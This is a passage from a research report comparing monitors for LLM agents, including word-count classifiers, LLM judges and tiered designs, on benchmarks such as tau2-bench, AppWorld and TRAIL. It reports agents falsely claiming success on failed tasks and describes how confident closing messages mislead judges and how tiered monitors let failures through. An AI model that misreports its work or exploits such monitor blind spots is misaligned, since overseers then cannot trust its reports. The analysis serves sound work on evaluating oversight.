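A monitor can handle at least some changes during a run if somebody updates the reference it checks against. Maat's analysis of company processes included authorised amendments during the run, and none of its five halts in those processes was a false alarm. Informal changes are harder to handle. If a customer writes "actually, let's do 15%", the monitor has to determine whether the contract has changed or the customer is asking for something the contract forbids.

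Planted defects can also make a checker look better than it is. Elina's planted defects included excessive discounts, inflated payouts and wrong tax treatment, and Maat has rules for all three. Copty and colleagues also built a benchmark of 887 requests, on which the profile raised the average F1 over four classes from 45% to 79%. The correct labels depend on the agent's policy, role and configuration, and the profile is extracted from those same sources. The AgentDojo result is more convincing because its labels come from what happened in the environment.

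The simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026) shows how easy such a test can be. Its monitor flagged all seven agents with planted drift and passed all ten others. The drifted agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm threshold, while the normal agents whose scores the paper gives stayed below 0.9 times. No drifted agent scored near the threshold, so the simulation didn't test whether the monitor can tell a small but harmful change from ordinary variation.

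## Pattern detectors and LLM judges on the same benchmarks, and in tiers

Researchers have mostly tested monitors on different traces, so the reported scores can't be compared directly. Advani's study of false success comes closest to a fair comparison of text classifiers and LLM judges. A classifier that counts words beat every judge in the study, though all the runs came from single agents, not teams. The classifier's lead is real but smaller than the paper's best-known figures suggest.

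### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. Of these, 1,730 ended with the wrong database state, and the table shows how Advani classified them by matching text patterns in their closing messages. Advani reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between the patterns and a human reader, though the printed counts give about 0.84. GPT-5 agreed with the human on 83.5% of the 200 sampled runs, less often than the patterns did.

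| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims. But only one domain works this way, so another difference between the domains could also explain the 3%. The share of failures that were false successes varied just as much between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

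The second set contains 1,879 failed AppWorld runs by older models such as GPT-4o. Each agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, and the benchmark tests the outcome separately, so Advani needed no text patterns. In 1,425 of these runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success". The share depends on which runs Advani kept. Two agent designs never reported failure, so Advani left them out, along with all runs that ended without a status.

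### Counting words and asking judges

Advani's classifier gives each word or pair of words a TF-IDF weight, which rises with its frequency in the run and falls with the number of runs that contain it. XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, then learns which weights are associated with false successes and which with real ones. On tasks it had not been trained on, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83. A fine-tuned language model with 184 million parameters did no better, also reaching 0.83, and a simpler linear model reached 0.85.

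The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a score. The table gives the best result for each prompt, all from Sonnet 4.5.

| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full run | 0.576 |
| Full run without the closing message | 0.640 |
| Full run and a checklist | 0.576 |
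| User requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.605 |
| Full run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| Full run and the complete task specification | 0.632 |

Giving the judge the task specification made it a goal-anchored monitor, because the specification listed the expected actions and the judge could have compared them with the agent's calls. Adding the specification raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, but did not help Llama. A program that compared the final database with the required one would have been right every time, since the benchmark decides success that way.

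Advani's text format for the runs cuts tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300. If the judges received the same format, the cuts could have removed a wrong value before they read the run. All five models are also older than the best judges in Apollo Research's severity tests. A current model with complete logs might do much better, but nobody has published that test on these runs.

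### Why the judges failed

Advani found that confident closing messages misled the judges. GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama gave failed runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. All of these runs had failed, so a judge that ignored the agent's claims would have scored the two groups about equally. The best result came from a prompt without the closing message, which fits this explanation.

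AppWorld agents write no closing message, and Advani attributes the judges' errors there to mistaking long, complicated sequences of calls for progress. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached an AUROC of 0.54, and only after a prompt told it that calls that just read data can't complete a task that requires a change. The same prompt lowered Sonnet's score from 0.37 to 0.27. A classifier trained on the call sequences reached 0.95.

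But the AppWorld comparison doesn't measure how well either monitor detects failures. The judges' test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was "no" for all 200 runs. A judge that answered "no" with equal confidence every time would have an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 shows that it can tell false claims of success from admissions of failure, but the status field already records that difference.

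According to Advani's counts, the two agent designs claimed success in 2,014 runs, and 1,425 of those claims were false. That left about 589 successful runs for comparison, so a proper test was possible. A monitor that flagged every claim of success would have had a precision of 71%.

### What the classifier may have learned

Some of the classifier's AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench could come from recognising the domain. Telecoms runs make up 44% of the successes but 2% of the false successes. A rule that flagged every airline and retail run, and no telecoms run, would have an AUROC of 0.71 on the full collection. A classifier can learn such a rule from words like "flight". The classifier still reached 0.834 on the judges' test set, which Advani balanced across domains, but Advani doesn't say whether it was trained on the same tasks.

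The labels may also have helped the classifier, since every false success ends with a message that matches a completion pattern and no admission pattern, while a real success can end with any message. Advani tried to rule this out with two tests. Removing the 30 most informative terms lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier trained without the closing message reached 0.924. However, the first test, and apparently the second, used a random split, in which the same tasks occur in the training and test data, so the classifier may have recognised the difficult tasks.

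Moving a classifier from airline to retail tasks, or the reverse, reduced its AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the type of classifier. With 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the linear model recovered from 0.69 to 0.83, but XGBoost fell from 0.66 to 0.54. A developer using such a classifier should therefore collect labelled runs from their own service and probably start with the simpler linear model.

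A text monitor's performance can depend on which model simulates the customer. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that measures how far a run's text is from the text of successful runs. When they kept the same agent but replaced GPT-4o with an open Qwen model as the simulated customer, the monitor's AUROC dropped from 0.805 to 0.547.

### The 72% and the 13%

Advani's most striking result is that, at a flag rate of 10%, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. These two percentages come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. The calculations that follow are this report's, not Advani's. They start from the formula for precision given earlier, whose denominator is the flag rate:

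precision = recall × prevalence / flag rate

Prevalence here is the share of runs in the test set that are false successes, and it equals precision × flag rate / recall.

| Monitor | Flag rate | Recall | Precision | Implied prevalence | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5% | 51% | 72% | 7.1% | 71% |
| Classifier | 10% | 72% | 50% | 6.9% | 100% |
| Classifier | 20% | 89% | 31% | 7.0% | 100% |
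| Judge | 5% | 6% | 56% | 47% | 11% |
| Judge | 10% | 13% | 58% | 45% | 21% |
| Judge | 20% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 42% |

The paper's description of the data confirms the difference. The classifier's data had 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so 7.0% were false. The judges' set had about 95 false and 105 real ones, so 47.5% were false. The last column uses these two percentages. At 47.5%, a monitor that flags 10% of all runs can find at most 21% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct.

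On the judges' set, the classifier would have faced the same limit and would probably have found about 20% of the false successes, against the judge's 13%. On the classifier's set, the judge would have done only slightly better. Its published rates imply that it flagged about 13% of false successes and 8% of real successes. At a prevalence of 7% and a flag rate of 10%, its recall would be roughly 15%. The limit therefore made the comparison invalid, but the judge would have done poorly on either set.

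AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and by that measure the classifier still wins by 0.83 to 0.64.

The 72% also seems to come from the random split, where the classifier's AUROC was 0.94, not from the stricter test on new tasks. If the scores of false and real successes follow two bell curves of equal width, and 7% of the successes are false, an AUROC of 0.94 gives a recall of 51% at a flag rate of 5% and 72% at 10%, the same as the published figures. The same model gives rough estimates of recall for the other AUROCs.

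| Monitor and test | AUROC | Estimated recall at a 10% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, random split | 0.94 | 72% |
| Classifier, new tasks | 0.83 | 45% |
| Classifier, new domain | 0.67 | 23% |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 21% |

On new tasks in a familiar domain, the classifier would find two to three times as many false successes as the judge, rather than more than five times as many. In a new domain, it would have almost no advantage.

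### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to have run text patterns, an LLM judge and a goal-anchored monitor on the same traces from agent teams. Solomon and colleagues' tests of LumiMAS used agent teams and covered learned detectors and a GPT-4o judge. Advani gave a judge the task specification, which makes it a goal-anchored monitor, but ran it on single agents and without a text-pattern monitor for comparison.

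Naagarajan and Streif also come close, again with single agents. Their LLM judge had an AUROC of 0.433, slightly worse than guessing and far below the 0.72 they got by counting steps on the same runs. They searched for give-up phrases in different runs, and the comparison includes no goal-anchored monitor.

The judge, a 24-billion-parameter model called Mistral Small, scored each run from 0 to 100. It gave 640 of the 660 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successes. Naagarajan and Streif then used the probability the model assigned to the answer "failed" as a finer score, but this averaged 95.5% for successful runs and 93.7% for failed ones. The judge saw the customer's requests but not the required end state. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite handover to a human as one where the agent gave up.

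Results from different benchmarks are hard to combine, because a high score may only reflect a high failure rate. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) models a run as transitions between a few states, and raises an alarm when the agent cycles through states or stays in one for five steps. On runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, its F1 score was 0.904. Its precision was 85.9%, only 1.02 times that of random flagging, which implies that about 84% of the runs had failed. Flagging every run would have given an F1 score of about 0.91. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, the monitor's F1 score was lower, at 0.776, but its precision was 1.27 times the random level, so it was more useful there.

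### TRAIL and a vendor's claim

One company says its rules beat LLM judges by a wide margin on TRAIL, a public benchmark for finding errors in traces. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces for the benchmark (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, *TRAIL*, 2025). *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that a multi-agent system produced TRAIL's GAIA traces, while a single agent produced its programming traces.

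Joint accuracy credits a monitor only when it identifies both the type and the location of an error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the programming traces. On GAIA it found 54.6% of the locations, so it often located an error without classifying it correctly. Long traces made the task harder. The average GAIA trace had about 287,000 tokens, the longest had 7.5 million, and three of the eight models could not process the programming traces. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

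Tuomo Nikulainen writes for Pisama, which sells monitoring software. Nikulainen (2026) claims in *Why Heuristic Detectors Beat LLMs at Finding Agent Failures* that Pisama's 20 rule-based detectors reached a joint accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 11.9% for GPT-5.4, with no false alarms among 481 detections. One detector checks for repeated calls, and another checks whether names, dates and numbers from the input reappear in the output.

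These are a vendor's own figures, and they seem inconsistent. If each detection matches one error, 481 detections cover at most 57% of the 841 errors. The 60.1% matches 481 out of 800, so it may be the share of errors found in a subset. Nikulainen also writes that language models score "literally 0.00" on context handling and task orchestration, but Deshpande and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 0.18 and 0.47, respectively, for these categories.

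Nikulainen reports in *Heuristic Detectors vs LLM Judges* that the loop detector's F1 score was 1.000 on TRAIL but 0.652 on Pisama's own data. Tuning the rules on TRAIL's traces could explain the gap, but neither post says whether the developers did so.

Pisama also combined its rules with one call to Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When, the benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. According to Nikulainen, this combination named the right step in 24.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 Mini in 22.4%, percentages that match 14 and 13 of the benchmark's 58 hand-built traces. Both named the right agent in 60.3% of cases. The rules alone did so in 31.0%, and Nikulainen accepts that assigning blame requires a language model.

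### When a cheap monitor decides what the judge sees

Combining rules with a judge makes sense because each can catch faults the other may miss. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of a faulty database join that pairs every row of one table with every row of another. The result has plausible column names, so a language model could easily accept it, but a rule that counts rows would catch the fault at once. A judge can catch faults for which nobody has written a rule. Whether a tiered monitor benefits from both depends on how the tiers connect.

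Suppose that a pattern monitor has a recall of 0.25 and a judge has a recall of 0.77, and that whether one detects a failure is independent of whether the other does. If the judge sees only the runs that the patterns flag, both have to detect a failure for the system to report it:

joint recall = 0.25 × 0.77 ≈ 0.19

If both see every run and either can raise an alarm, the system misses a failure only when both miss it:

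joint recall = 1 − (0.75 × 0.23) ≈ 0.83

The same two monitors can therefore find fewer than a fifth of the failures or more than four fifths. The next table also assumes that 500 of the 10,000 runs failed and that the false-alarm rates are 5% for the patterns and 10% for the judge. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Failures found | False alarms | Precision | Runs the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
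| Patterns only | 125 | 475 | 21% | 0 |
| Judge only | 385 | 950 | 29% | 10,000 |
| Judge reads only what the patterns flag | 96 | 48 | 67% | 600 |
| Either can raise an alarm | 414 | 1,378 | 23% | 10,000 |

The arrangement in the third row misses 404 of the 500 failures, despite its high precision and low cost. Even a perfect judge would catch only 125, because the patterns pass no other failures to the judge. LivePlan had the same limitation. Its rules determine when a language model gives a coding agent advice, and they never fired in 35 of 152 failed runs.

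The monitors' errors are rarely independent. If the judge catches everything the patterns catch, raising an alarm when either detects a failure gives a recall of 0.77, the same as the judge alone. In Advani's data, the classifier's and the best judge's scores correlated at 0.41, and combining them with weights of 75% and 25% raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

A first tier that limits which runs reach the judge should therefore have high recall, even if it raises many false alarms. Advani's classifier found 89% of false successes when it flagged 20% of runs, and adding a hypothetical judge with 77% recall would give a joint recall of about 69%. Under the bell-curve model, the classifier's recall on new tasks is about 64%, which would reduce the joint recall to 49%. Advani's actual judges were much weaker than the hypothetical one. Developers can measure what the first tier misses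 by also sending a random sample of unflagged runs to the judge or a person.

Pisama passes a run to the next tier when the cheaper checks are inconclusive. According to Nikulainen, every run is checked for repeated and corrupted states, and may then go to an embedding comparison ($0.01 to $0.02), an LLM judge ($0.02 to $0.10) and finally a person. If the software counts a run that matches no rule as healthy rather than inconclusive, a silent failure with ordinary wording and structure will never reach the judge.

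A first tier may also respond to only one kind of fault. The answer-withholding monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* mainly detects errors that occur when tools run. It withheld 33.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers but 2.8% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ran few tools.

### Cost and delay

Lightweight monitors are much faster than LLM judges. Advani's classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, while a call to a judge took about four seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 runs would take the classifier 12 seconds and the judge 11 hours if the calls ran one after another. A developer can run many calls in parallel, so the delay matters most when a monitor has to approve each handoff before the next agent starts, as Maat does with coded checks. Four seconds at each of ten handoffs would add 40 seconds to a run.

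The price of a judge depends heavily on the model. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four language models on 100 hand-labelled runs, with nine yes-or-no questions per run.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | $3.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | $4.89 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 at a twenty-ninth of the price. These accuracies are probably too high, for the same reason as o1's 94% on the MAST labels. The runs came from general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and judging longer traces like TRAIL's would cost far more.

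Having people review the alarms can cost more than running the judge. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per trace for 30 to 40 minutes of work. At that rate, reviewing the 1,792 alarms in the last row of the invented example would cost about $22,700, while 10,000 GPT-5.4 judge calls at roughly $0.05 each would cost about $500. Checking an alarm should take less time than a full annotation, but even at a tenth of the price, the reviews would cost more than four times as much as the judge.
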